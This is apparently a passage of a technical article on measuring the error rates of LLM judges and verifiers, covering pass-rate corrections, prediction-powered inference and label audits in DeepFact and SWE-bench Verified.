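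Statisticians estimate the effect of such clustering with a design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the average number of items per cluster and r is the correlation between errors within a cluster. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would carry the same information. D3-Gym has about 7.3 incorrect solutions per task. With an illustrative r of 0.5, the design effect would be 4.15, and the 365 incorrect solutions would be equivalent to about 88 independent ones. The 95% interval for the scripts' 9% false-accept rate would then widen from about 6–12% to 5–17%. A developer can avoid guessing r by resampling whole tasks instead of single solutions when computing the interval.

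Choosing items by verdict creates a different problem. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis sessions, checked its judge on 225 answers the judge had accepted and 225 it had rejected. The annotators saw the question, the reference answer and the response, but not the verdict. They found that 22 of the accepted answers were wrong and 9 of the rejected ones were right.

These counts give a precision of about 90%, but estimating the false-accept rate requires weighting them by how often the judge accepts answers in use. The counts imply a false-accept rate of 2.5% if the judge accepts 20% of answers and 29% if it accepts 80%. A confusion matrix from a verdict-balanced sample is therefore misleading without this weighting, although balancing is a sensible way to find both kinds of error.

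Picking the best of several judges inflates the measured accuracy, just as picking the best of several prompts does. Suppose ten judges are each 90% accurate and make independent errors on 100 items. The best of them will score about 94% on average, and there is a 45% chance that at least one will reach 95%. The inflation is smaller when the judges share errors.

The remedy is to choose the judge on one set of outputs and test only that judge on another. If all the candidates must be tested on the same set, the developer can make the test stricter for each one. With five candidates and a 2% limit on false accepts, each judge must correctly reject 228 incorrect outputs in a row, instead of 149, to keep the chance of passing any unfit judge at 5% or less.

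### Correcting a pass rate

Even a verifier that has passed its test reports a biased pass rate, but if the developer knows the error rates, simple algebra removes the bias. As before, the observed pass rate p is Se × b + f × (1 − b), with b for the base rate, Se for sensitivity and f for the false-accept rate. Collecting the terms in b gives p = f + b × (Se − f), and therefore

b = (p − f) / (Se − f).

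The running example's observed pass rate of 72.5% corrects to (0.725 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.525 / 0.75 = 70%, which is the true value.

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues proposed it for LLM judges. In practice, people have to estimate the error rates from a calibration set, which is a set of outputs with both human labels and verdicts. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give an approximate variance for the corrected rate:

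variance ≈ [p(1 − p) / M + b² × Se(1 − Se) / n₁ + (1 − b)² × f(1 − f) / n₀] / J².

M is the number of verdicts, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of correct and incorrect outputs in the calibration set, and J is Se − f. Increasing M reduces only the first term. A low J makes all three terms larger because the formula divides them by J².

Suppose the example verifier has judged 10,000 outputs, and people have labeled 200 others and found 140 of them correct. The standard error of the corrected rate is 2.8 percentage points. The share of correct outputs among the 200 alone would have a standard error of 3.2 points, so the verifier's 10,000 verdicts reduce the error by only about 0.4 points.

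The formula can also give an impossible result. If this verifier accepted 15% of a weak model's outputs, the corrected pass rate would be −6.7%. Either chance or a wrong estimate of the error rates could cause this, and reporting the result as zero would hide the problem.

### Adjusting many verdicts with a few labels

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same 200 labels. It estimates the verifier's net bias directly, without separating false accepts from false rejects. Suppose people mark 138 of the 200 outputs as correct (69%) and the verifier accepts 143 of them (71.5%). The verifier's acceptance rate is then 2.5 points too high on this sample. If it accepts 72.5% of the other 10,000 outputs, the estimated share of correct outputs is 72.5% − 2.5%, or 70%.

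A refined version called PPI++ controls how much the verdicts count:

estimate = human pass rate + λ × (verifier's pass rate on the large set − verifier's pass rate on the labeled set).

Setting λ to 0 removes the effect of the verdicts, and setting it to 1 gives the basic method. The best value depends on how closely the verdicts track the labels. For the example verifier, it is about 0.77, which gives an estimate of 69% + 0.77 × 1%, or 69.8%.

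| Method, with 200 human labels and 10,000 verdicts | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.2 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 2.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 2.1 points |

With the best λ, the 200 human labels and the verifier together give an estimate as precise as about 480 human labels would alone, and the method is never less precise than using the same human labels without the verifier. The estimate is unbiased whatever the verifier's error rates, as long as the labeled outputs are a random sample of those the developer wants to measure. Developers have to estimate λ from the data, though, and studies that Choi and colleagues cite found that this adds substantial uncertainty when there are few labels.

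### When the compared systems have different error rates

With the Rogan-Gladen correction, a developer could estimate the verifier's sensitivity and false-accept rate once and reuse them for every model, whereas prediction-powered inference needs new labels for each. But reuse is valid only if the verifier makes errors at the same rates on every model's outputs, and those rates differed widely across Rosset and colleagues' web agents.

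Suppose model A is right on 50% of tasks and model B on 47%. The verifier accepts 95% of correct outputs from both, but it accepts 20% of A's incorrect outputs and 30% of B's. It therefore passes 57.5% of A's outputs and 60.6% of B's, which puts B ahead by 3 points even though A is more accurate. Correcting both pass rates with the error rates measured on A gives 50% for A and 54.1% for B. The correction increases B's false lead to 4 points because it divides the gap between the pass rates by J, which is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75.

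*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this with simulations and real data. In the simulations, one model was 5 points more accurate than the other, and the judge had a J of only 0.3 on the weaker model. When J was 0.6 on the stronger model, the shared correction had more bias than the uncorrected verdicts, and its confidence intervals contained the true gap less often. Correcting each model with its own error rates removed much of the bias but could give very imprecise estimates, while PPI++ stayed comparatively stable.

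The real data come from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B, using two judges. The table gives each judge's J on each model's answers.

| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3 12B | J on Qwen 2.5 7B | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.02) |
| Math, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.08) |
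| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | −0.35 (−0.51 to −0.19) |

In biology, where both judges were much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, a shared correction produced a confident estimate of the accuracy difference with the wrong sign. The estimates for math were better, but the raw verdicts were still inaccurate. The two models' true accuracies differed by 0.3 points, but Mistral Large's verdicts put the other model ahead by 4.6 points.

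Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference and its interval. If the interval excludes zero, the developer shouldn't share a correction between the models. If it includes zero, sharing may still be unsafe, because a small sample gives a wide interval that can include zero even when the models differ. The check requires human labels for every model, so the developer still has to do some of the labeling that sharing was meant to avoid.

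Other corrections try to allow for judges that are more accurate on some outputs than others. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's two error rates into the estimation and has a version that lets them vary between kinds of output. Removing a suspected bias, such as a preference for long answers, is riskier because people may share the preference. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, adjusting for length made a judge worse at picking the best summaries in a dataset where length and human scores had a correlation of 0.79. The adjustment helped on another dataset, whose human labels didn't favor length. A developer needs some human labels to tell which case applies.

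### How many human reviews to buy

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns this kind of estimate into a planning formula. The developer first works out n*, the number of human labels that would give the desired precision without a judge. If the judge rates N outputs and people review a random n of them, the same precision requires

n = N / (1 + (N / n* − 1) / (1 − R²)).

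R² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings predict. For accept-or-reject verdicts, it is the square of phi, the correlation described earlier, so the example verifier has an R² of about 0.59.

In Kim's main example, n* is 200 and R² is 0.70. With 2,000 judge ratings, 65 human reviews are enough, but with 400, about 92 are needed. Each additional judge rating helps less, because the number of human reviews needed, n, never falls below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here. When R² is 0.1 and n* is 100, increasing the judge ratings from 200 to 400 reduces the human reviews needed from 95 to 92.

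For the example verifier, suppose the developer wants to estimate the pass rate to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. This would take about 900 human reviews on their own, but only about 390 if they are combined with 10,000 of the verifier's verdicts.

Agreement between judges and experts can vary widely within one evaluation. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which weighted kappa ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 criteria. Sending more human reviews to the criteria that the judge predicts poorly makes sense, but the gain is modest. Kim works through a case with 500 items in each of two groups, an R² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second, and an n* of 200. The best split needs 94 reviews, 33 in the first group and 61 in the second. By the same formula, reviewing both groups at an equal rate takes about 101. The largest saving over an equal rate in Kim's comparisons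 was 12.9%. A bad split requires far more reviews, since reviewing 150 items in the first group and 45 in the second gives no better precision than the best split.

The formula depends on an R² from a pilot study, and if the pilot overestimates it, the developer will collect too few reviews. If a developer plans for an R² of 0.70 and collects 65 reviews, but the true value is 0.50, the result will only be as precise as one based on 126 human labels instead of 200. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low R². The formula also treats a single person's rating as the truth, so it doesn't cover the labeling errors discussed earlier.

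Choi and colleagues ask when calibrating a judge needs fewer human labels than having people check outputs directly. They had eight models judge each other's answers, which gave 56 pairs of a judge and an evaluated model. The judge saved labels in only 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro, which adds images. GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B did best, with each calibration label worth 1.45 direct ones. Claude Sonnet 5 was 84% accurate when judging GPT-5.5, but each calibration label was worth only 0.25 direct ones.

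These figures leave out the work of finding enough correct and incorrect outputs for calibration, so real savings would be even smaller. However, they apply to the Rogan-Gladen correction, which uses human labels only to measure the judge's error rates. Prediction-powered inference also uses the labels as direct evidence about the evaluated model, so it might still save some labels for a pair that fails Choi and colleagues' criterion.

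They also tested a cheaper method: grouping outputs by the evaluated model's stated confidence and sampling from each group in proportion to its size. The confidence figures were badly calibrated, but they only had to separate easier outputs from harder ones. With 200 labels, the typical error in GPT-5.5's estimated accuracy was 2.46 points. Plain random sampling would need about 250 labels to do as well. Sampling equally from every group was much worse, with a typical error of 4.56 points, because it used many labels on small groups.

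### A limit on what a judge can save

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. This is because the largest possible saving depends on the correlation between verdicts and true labels, and the square of that correlation can't exceed 0.5 for such a judge.

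For example, suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 outputs and a judge's verdicts are also right on 90. The judge could reach that accuracy by accepting every output, but its verdicts would then contain no information. If it instead makes five false accepts and five false rejects, each human label used with the judge is worth about 1.25 used without it. If all ten errors are false rejects, each is worth 1.8, still below the limit of 2.

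The proof assumes that each output is either right or wrong, that the judge gives one of two verdicts, and that the human-labeled outputs are an independent random sample. A slightly weaker result holds for judges that give continuous scores. In experiments on MMLU (a multiple-choice test) and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues saw savings above a factor of two only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones.

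The limit matters most for new models that may be better than any available judge. For such a model, accept-or-reject verdicts can't reach the R² of 0.70 in Kim's example, and a developer who needs the precision of 200 human labels still needs at least 100. The limit doesn't apply when checking is easier than solving, such as when a verifier can run a program and see that it fails. It also doesn't apply to the example verifier, because its verdicts are right 90.5% of the time on a model that is right 70% of the time. With that verifier, each human label is worth up to 2.5.

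### Separating systems of similar quality

High agreement with human labels doesn't guarantee that a judge will rank models correctly. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge agrees with the true labels on a share r of outputs, its bias can be as large as 1 − r in either direction. With 95% agreement, the judge might score one model 5 points too high and another 5 points too low, so agreement alone guarantees the right order only for models more than 10 points apart. For models 2 points apart, the guarantee requires agreement above 99%.

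Their worst case is a judge that grades two-choice questions by its own answers. Suppose each model correctly answers every question the judge gets right and some that the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers as errors, so the best model gets the lowest score and the ranking is reversed.

Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, measured how well automatic evaluators handle close comparisons. They used Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) to compare the evaluators' rankings with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena, which is based on users' votes between anonymous answers. They computed tau first over all pairs of models, then only over pairs whose automatic scores differed by less than the improvement recent papers typically report.

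| Evaluator | Typical reported improvement | Tau, all pairs | Tau, close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 2 points | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Arena-Hard | 2 points | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| MixEval-Hard | 2 points | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| MT-Bench | 0.5 points | 0.79 | 0.35 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.87 means the evaluator orders about 93% of pairs as people do, and a tau of 0.20 means about 60%. Guessing would give 50%. The high overall figure comes mostly from pairs that are easy to tell apart. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) makes the same point about search systems, where comparing a more varied set of systems raises the correlation even if the judge can't tell the best ones apart.

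The drop probably has causes besides poor judgment. AlpacaEval uses 805 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points from the choice of prompts alone. Even a perfect judge would therefore often misorder models less than 2 points apart. The human ranking is also least certain for close pairs. Whatever the cause, developers should validate a judge on pairs of systems as close as those it will compare.

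Detecting small gaps also requires far larger samples than most benchmarks have. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 70% and 68% at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs perfect labels for about 8,400 outputs from each system. Even if the example verifier has the same error rates for both systems, it shrinks that 2-point gap to 1.5 points, which raises the requirement to about 14,100 outputs from each. Running both systems on the same tasks reduces the number of outputs needed.

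## Settling a dispute between the verifier and the reference label

The calculations so far assume that the human labels are right, so a developer still needs a way to find and correct the wrong ones.

As with disputes between labelers, the remedy depends on the cause. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), a protocol for a study of AI that detects prostate cancer, distinguishes errors by the software that extracts facts from text, errors by the human annotators, and ambiguity in the source. Only extraction errors count against the software. The protocol reports ambiguous cases separately because they limit how accurate any method could be. A verifier's developer can report ambiguous items separately too. If an adjudicator can't settle 20 disputes, for example, the developer can report the verifier's score twice, first counting it as right on all 20 and then as wrong on all 20.

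### Audit, then score

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, propose a procedure for disputes that they call audit-then-score. They developed it for checking deep research reports, which are long documents that AI agents write after searching the web. The verifier has to decide whether the scientific literature supports each claim in a report. The procedure works as follows:

1. Experts give every claim a label and write down the reason for it. This is the first version of the benchmark.
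2. The verifier judges every claim.
3. Wherever its verdict differs from the label, the verifier submits evidence and a written argument.
4. An adjudicator, who can be an expert or another AI agent, compares that argument with the recorded reason. If the verifier's case is stronger, the adjudicator accepts its verdict and argument as the new label and reason.
5. The accepted changes produce a new version of the benchmark.
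6. Only then does the verifier get a score, which is its agreement with the new labels.

One of the team's examples comes from SciFact, an older set of scientific claims, which labels the claim "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer" as supported. The evidence on record is a study that found no convincing link between common variants of this gene and the disease. The team's own verifier, DeepFact-Eval, flagged the label on the grounds that some variants do raise the risk. The reviewer agreed with the verifier's verdict because the study's finding covers only common variants, while the claim covers the whole gene.

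*Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an Amazon Science post about the project, argues that experts do better when they compare two written cases than when they have to find the evidence themselves. That's plausible, but a well-written wrong argument can also mislead them. The adjudicator has to read the verifier's argument, but doesn't have to know whose it is. For some of the SciFact disputes, Huang and colleagues gave experts both arguments without telling them which came from the verifier.

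### An experiment with PhD students

The team tested the procedure with PhD students who had published as first authors in the fields they were checking. Each student wrote six research questions, and three AI systems wrote reports answering them. The student then chose one report from each system to check. The test set has 15 reports, so there were apparently only five students.

The team sampled about 40 claims per report, favoring important claims and ones that an AI checker had flagged as doubtful. The final test set has 621 claims, including 143 hidden tests with known answers. The team created 120 of these by altering real sentences to make them false. For example, they changed the frequency of antibiotic-resistance genes from about one per 1,000 soil bacteria to one per 300. The other 23 were true claims with a narrow scope and an explicit citation. The students knew that there were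 hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

In round 0, the students labeled the claims alone. In each later round, they settled disputes with a new verifier. They didn't know how good each verifier was, and their instructions warned them that both its answers and their own contained errors.

| Round | Verifier | Claims the students worked on | Share of expert time | Accuracy of labels on known-answer claims |
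|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

About two thirds of the improvement came in the first audit. The last audit still added 4.9 points in the team's significance test, which uses a slightly higher starting figure for round 2. Resampling whole reports gives a 95% interval of 1.4 to 7.9 points for that gain, but the interval should probably be wider because each student checked three reports, so the reports are not independent.

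The audits took about a third of the expert time. Based on each round's share of that time and its number of claims, auditing a claim in round 1 took about 55% as long as labeling one from scratch, and auditing one in rounds 2 and 3 took about 30% as long. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to the students' growing familiarity with the reports and the evidence.

### Measuring the disputes

The dispute rate is the share of items on which the verifier and the label disagree. The overturn rate is the share of those disputes in which the adjudicator changes the label. *DeepFact* breaks down the first audit's results on the 143 known-answer claims by whether the student, the verifier and the revised label were right, so we can calculate both rates. The next table reduces each answer to "supported" or "unsupported".

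| Measure | Calculation | Round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute rate | Disputes / items | 63 / 143 = 44% |
| Overturn rate | Changed labels / disputes | 36 / 63 = 57% |
| Known-answer accuracy before the audit | Right labels / known-answer items | 87 / 143 = 60.8% |
| Known-answer accuracy after the audit | Right labels / known-answer items | 115 / 143 = 80.4% |

The students worked on 58% of all claims in that round, well above the 44% dispute rate. One likely reason is that the full procedure also distinguishes claims that the literature contradicts from claims on which it is inconclusive, so there are more ways to disagree. Another is that the AI checker used in the sampling was the same SmolAgents setup that served as the first verifier, so the sample contained unusually many claims that this verifier doubted.

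A high overturn rate can mean that the labels were bad or that the adjudicator gives in too easily. Known-answer items make it possible to tell the difference:

| | Student changed the label | Student kept the label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier right, label wrong | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Verifier wrong, label right | 4 | 19 | 23 |

The students accepted 80% of right corrections and were misled by 17% of wrong ones. These rates are uncertain because there were so few disputes. Even if the disputes were independent, the 95% intervals would be about 65% to 90% for the first rate and 7% to 37% for the second.

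At these rates, an audit improves the labels only if the verifier is right in more than about 18% of disputes. That is easy to achieve when four in ten labels are wrong, but not when most labels are right. Suppose 970 of 1,000 labels are right, the verifier is right on 85% of items, and its errors are independent of the labelers'. It will then dispute about 26 of the 30 wrong labels and 146 of the right ones. The adjudicator would correct about 20 labels and introduce errors in about 25, leaving the benchmark slightly worse.

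The fourth measure to record is the cost per dispute. The whole project took more than 400 expert-hours. If exactly 400 had gone into this test set, each dispute would have taken about 14 minutes in round 1 and 7.5 minutes in later rounds. At the students' average pay of about $30 an hour, that is roughly $7 and $4. The real figures were probably lower, since some of the hours went into a separate set of 323 claims. Running DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 costs another $1.16 per claim, and it has to judge all 621 claims to find the disputes, which adds about $3 to the cost of each dispute in round 2.

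### Auditing fewer disputes, or changing fewer labels

Huang and colleagues replayed the experiment to see whether the students could have done less work. In each round, they sent only a random share of disputes to adjudication and left the other disputed labels unchanged. The table gives the accuracy of the labels on known-answer claims.

| Share of disputes audited | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
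|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66.4% | 68.5% | 76.2% |
| 50% | 72.0% | 76.2% | 85.3% |
| 75% | 73.4% | 81.8% | 89.5% |
| 100% | 80.4% | 85.3% | 90.9% |

Auditing three quarters of the disputes came within 1.4 points of auditing them all, but only after three rounds. A developer who can run only one round loses much more accuracy by skipping disputes. The figures are also somewhat noisy. The expected first-round gain is proportional to the share of disputes audited, so auditing 75% of them should give about 75.5% accuracy, rather than the observed 73.4%.

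The team also tried a stricter rule that changed a label only if both the student and an AI adjudicator agreed. Compared with the original rule, it raised accuracy from 86% to 88% in round 2 and lowered it from 90.9% to 90.2% in round 3. On 143 claims, that is a gain of about three claims and a loss of one, which is too little to choose between the rules. In principle, a stricter rule suits a benchmark whose labels are already good, because most proposed changes to those labels will be wrong.

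### AI agents as adjudicators

Experts are expensive, so the team also had the three verifiers adjudicate each other's work. Each verifier first judged the known-answer claims alone, then compared its answer and argument with another verifier's and made a final decision. In every pairing, the final decisions were more accurate than the other verifier's original answers. When the two versions of DeepFact-Eval adjudicated each other, the final decisions were more accurate than either version alone.

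The results were similar whether the stronger verifier adjudicated the weaker one's work or the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the available evidence limits the result more than the adjudicator's skill does. They may be right, but the three verifiers probably share errors that none of them can correct, because two use the same software and two use the same model. Each adjudicator was also a party to the dispute, which would be unacceptable for a human judge and is at least a weakness here. A developer who wants an AI agent to adjudicate should first measure how often it accepts right corrections and how often wrong ones mislead it, as with the students.

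### Why the revised score is too high

Correcting only the disputed labels biases the verifier's score upward, whether the adjudicator is an expert, an agent or a panel. Suppose the verifier disagrees with the label on 120 of 1,000 items, so its score is 88%. The adjudicator reviews those 120 items and overturns 50 labels. The verifier now agrees with 930 labels, which raises its score to 93%.

The other 880 items still need checking, because the verifier and the label may both be wrong on some of them. If a random audit finds that 4% of the agreed items are wrong on both sides, about 35 of the 880 apparent successes are really errors. The better estimate of the verifier's accuracy is then (930 − 35) / 1,000, or about 89.5%. In general, for accept-or-reject verdicts and an adjudicator who is right,

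accuracy = (1 − d) × (1 − w) + d × o,

where d is the dispute rate, o is the overturn rate and w is the share of agreed items that are wrong. Leaving out the audit amounts to assuming that w is zero. With a pass target of 90%, this verifier would fail on the original labels, pass on the revised ones and narrowly fail on the better estimate.

The revised score can't fall below the original one, whoever adjudicates, because reviewing only the disputes can't turn an agreement into a disagreement. An adjudicator who flipped a coin would overturn about 60 of the 120 disputed labels and raise the score to 94%, higher than the careful adjudicator's 93%.

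Medical researchers call this practice discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) defines it as counting a result as correct whenever a new test and an imperfect older test agree, and using a third test to decide when they don't. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned test developers against it in 2007. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* gives an example with 220 patients. The new test agrees with the older one on 211 of them, or 95.9%. After a third test settles the nine disputes, the apparent agreement rises to 99.5%, but the new test is actually right about 212 patients, or 96.4%. The older test makes the same mistake in seven of the new test's eight errors, so nobody retests those seven patients.

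Retesting the specimens on which two methods disagree can change published results substantially. In *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay for the simultaneous detection of Mycoplasma pneumoniae*, a test's sensitivity for one kind of bacteria rose from 91% to 100% after retesting, and its specificity rose from 96% to 100%. The two methods had originally disagreed on only three specimens. According to *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, statisticians typically don't recommend this kind of retesting because it produces biased estimates.

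The known-answer claims in *DeepFact* can be used to measure the bias for an AI verifier. SmolAgents had a true accuracy of 73%, but it agreed with 56% of the original labels and 81% of the revised ones, so the original labels understated its accuracy and the revised labels overstated it. The overstatement arose mainly because the student and the verifier were both wrong on 16 of the 80 claims on which they agreed.

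*Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) describes a tendency to wrongly agree, in which a new test is at least as likely to be wrong as right when the older test is wrong. SmolAgents had no such tendency overall. It was wrong on 29% of the claims the students got wrong and 26% of those they got right, so its errors were almost independent of theirs. The shared errors still added 11 points to its score, and verifiers that make the same mistakes as people more often will gain more.

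Shared errors can distort the false-accept rate more than the overall score. In the 1,000-item example, suppose the revised labels mark 320 outputs as incorrect, and 35 of the verifier's 70 remaining errors are false accepts. Its false-accept rate appears to be 35 / 320, or 10.9%. If the 35 shared errors are all flawed outputs that both the verifier and the revised labels accepted, the verifier actually made 70 false accepts among 355 incorrect outputs, a rate of 19.7%.

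### Auditing the agreed items

For unbiased estimates, FDA requires the third test to be a true reference standard and to cover at least some of the cases on which the first two tests agree. For a verifier, this means having people label a random sample of the items on which the verifier and the reference label agree. They should do this without seeing the existing answers, because two matching answers would anchor them even more strongly than one. Mixing agreed and disputed items also helps, so reviewers can't tell them apart.

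In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two annotators judged 300 claims, 50 from each of six versions of a benchmark, without seeing the automatic labels. The audit wasn't limited to disagreements, and the annotators could answer that the evidence didn't settle the claim.

The sample of agreed items has to be fairly large. If reviewers find eight errors in 200 agreed items, the error rate is 4%, but the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 8%. In the 1,000-item example, that interval puts the verifier's accuracy between about 86% and 91%. The range is wide, but it excludes the revised score of 93%.

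The time required probably explains why teams skip this step. At the speeds in the *DeepFact* experiment, labeling 200 agreed items from scratch would take three to six times as long as adjudicating the 120 disputes.

An audit of disputes also doesn't give the error rate of a whole benchmark, and neither does an audit of a public coding benchmark that examines only failures. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a filter flagged 1,140 cybersecurity questions on which models disagreed with the published answer. A GPT-5.4 verifier with web search checked 998 of them and judged 23.8% to be mislabeled. The paper presents this figure only as the error rate among the flagged questions the verifier checked. Human annotators then confirmed 46 of 50 sampled verifier decisions.

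Huang and colleagues are less careful when they test DeepFact-Eval on other benchmarks. The verifier disagreed with SciFact's labels on 29 of 188 claims, for an accuracy of 84.6%, and the team examined only those 29. In 12 of them, SciFact's evidence didn't support its own label. Experts could settle 10 of the other 17 and sided with the verifier in four of those 10. The team counted all 12 in the verifier's favor, applied the four-in-ten rate to all 17, and estimated the verifier's accuracy at 94.7%.

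But weak evidence for a label doesn't prove that the opposite verdict is right, and nobody checked the 159 claims on which the verifier and SciFact agreed. Crediting the verifier with only the four disputes that experts settled in its favor gives an accuracy of 86.7%. The audit is good evidence that SciFact has label errors, but it doesn't establish that the verifier is 94.7% accurate.

### How far to trust the 90.9%

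The paper concludes that experts are much better auditors than one-shot labelers. The first audit supports part of this. The students' revised labels were right on 80.4% of the known-answer claims, more than the students alone (60.8%) or the verifier alone (72.7%). A perfect adjudicator of the same disputes would have reached 88.8%.

The later figures are harder to interpret because 120 of the 143 known-answer claims are false, so a labeler who marked everything "unsupported" would score 84%. The final 90.9% means 130 correct labels, which could be 114 of the false claims and 16 of the true ones, or 107 of the false claims and all 23 true ones. In the rest of the test set, only 27% of claims are unsupported. With that mix, the first case would give an accuracy of about 76% and the second about 97%. Developers who use known-answer claims should therefore report accuracy separately for true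 and false ones.

Disputes over constructed errors may also be easier to settle than disputes over real ones. A changed number or a swapped citation conflicts with a specific source, so a verifier that finds the source has decisive evidence. In contrast, one of the real errors was a claim that reinforcement learning is the most promising approach to a scheduling problem, which no single document can confirm or refute. The team partly addressed this difference by basing its alterations on mistakes it had observed in real reports.

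The students also saw the same claims up to four times, so some of the improvement may have come from extra time and familiarity. No comparison group relabeled the claims without a verifier's help. The verifiers also changed between rounds, so the experiment can't separate the effect of better adjudication from the effect of better arguments.

About a month after the last round, the students reviewed the ordinary claims again and gave the same answer 92.7% of the time. This shows that their opinions were stable, but they could see all the verifiers' arguments again, so any argument that misled them before could have misled them a second time.

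The revised labels also affect the comparison between verifiers. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 scored 83.4% on the finished benchmark, and GPT-Researcher, the best competing system, scored 69.1%. By then, DeepFact-Eval had been used to challenge the labels in two rounds, once with each model, while GPT-Researcher had not been used to challenge them at all. The team didn't run further audits because no competitor did better than DeepFact-Eval on the known-answer claims. That result supports the ranking, but some of the 14-point gap probably comes from DeepFact-Eval's role in revising the labels.

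### Keeping revised labels sound

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can gradually fit a benchmark to the reasoning style or search habits of the verifiers and adjudicators involved. They plan to use mainly AI adjudicators for future updates, which makes this drift more likely, and they propose several safeguards:

- Maintainers keep monitoring accuracy on the hidden known-answer claims.
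- A verifier can trigger an audit only if it is more accurate on those claims than the current labels are.
- Experts re-audit the benchmark once accumulated changes exceed 5% of its labels.
- Every release has a version number and a list of changes, and every published score names the version.
- Comparisons over time use a frozen version, or the maintainers rescore old outputs on the new one.
- Updates stop when the budget runs out, when known-answer accuracy levels off, or at a date set in advance.

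The rule for triggering an audit is useful because it keeps weak verifiers from spoiling good labels. The 5% threshold looks arbitrary but is low enough to matter. The students changed 25% of the labels on the known-answer claims in the first audit alone, and the 50 changes in the 1,000-item example are exactly 5%.

Hidden known-answer claims can expose errors that no verifier disputes, but only the kinds of errors that the maintainers thought to plant. They lose their value if they leak or if developers tune verifiers on them, so the maintainers need to replace them periodically. For ordinary claims, the expert re-audit should include a random sample of labels that nobody has challenged, because labels that drift toward a verifier's style draw fewer disputes.

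A developer can also avoid much of the bias by keeping the original results. In *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, researchers investigated disagreements between a test for joint infections and the comparison method and published their findings, but they calculated the test's performance from the original results. Similarly, a verifier's developer can publish the original confusion matrix, the overturned labels with the adjudicator's reasons, and an accuracy estimate that includes the audit of agreed items.

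## Auditing disputed test items

When the verifier is a set of program tests, it gives a verdict without reasons. If capable models keep failing the same task, either the models or the tests are wrong, and someone has to read the task description, the tests and the failed solutions to find out which.

### SWE-bench Verified

The 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from public Python projects. Each task has a description of the problem and the tests that go with the project's own fix. The model receives the description and the code but not the tests, and its solution must pass every test. OpenAI created the set in 2024 from 1,699 tasks in an older benchmark. Three experts reviewed each task, and OpenAI removed those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests.

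By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and if any of them flagged an issue, another team checked it. This extra check is essential with so many reviewers, because if each engineer wrongly flags a sound problem 10% of the time, there is a 47% chance that at least one of six will do so.

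The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems, or 82.

| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow (they require details of implementation that the description doesn't mention) | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide (they check functions that the description doesn't ask for) | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

One task with narrow tests asks for a change that lets a diagramming tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails with an import error. In a task with wide tests, the project's original change fixed three problems in a mathematical function, but the description covers only one. Models often fixed that one but failed the tests for the other two.

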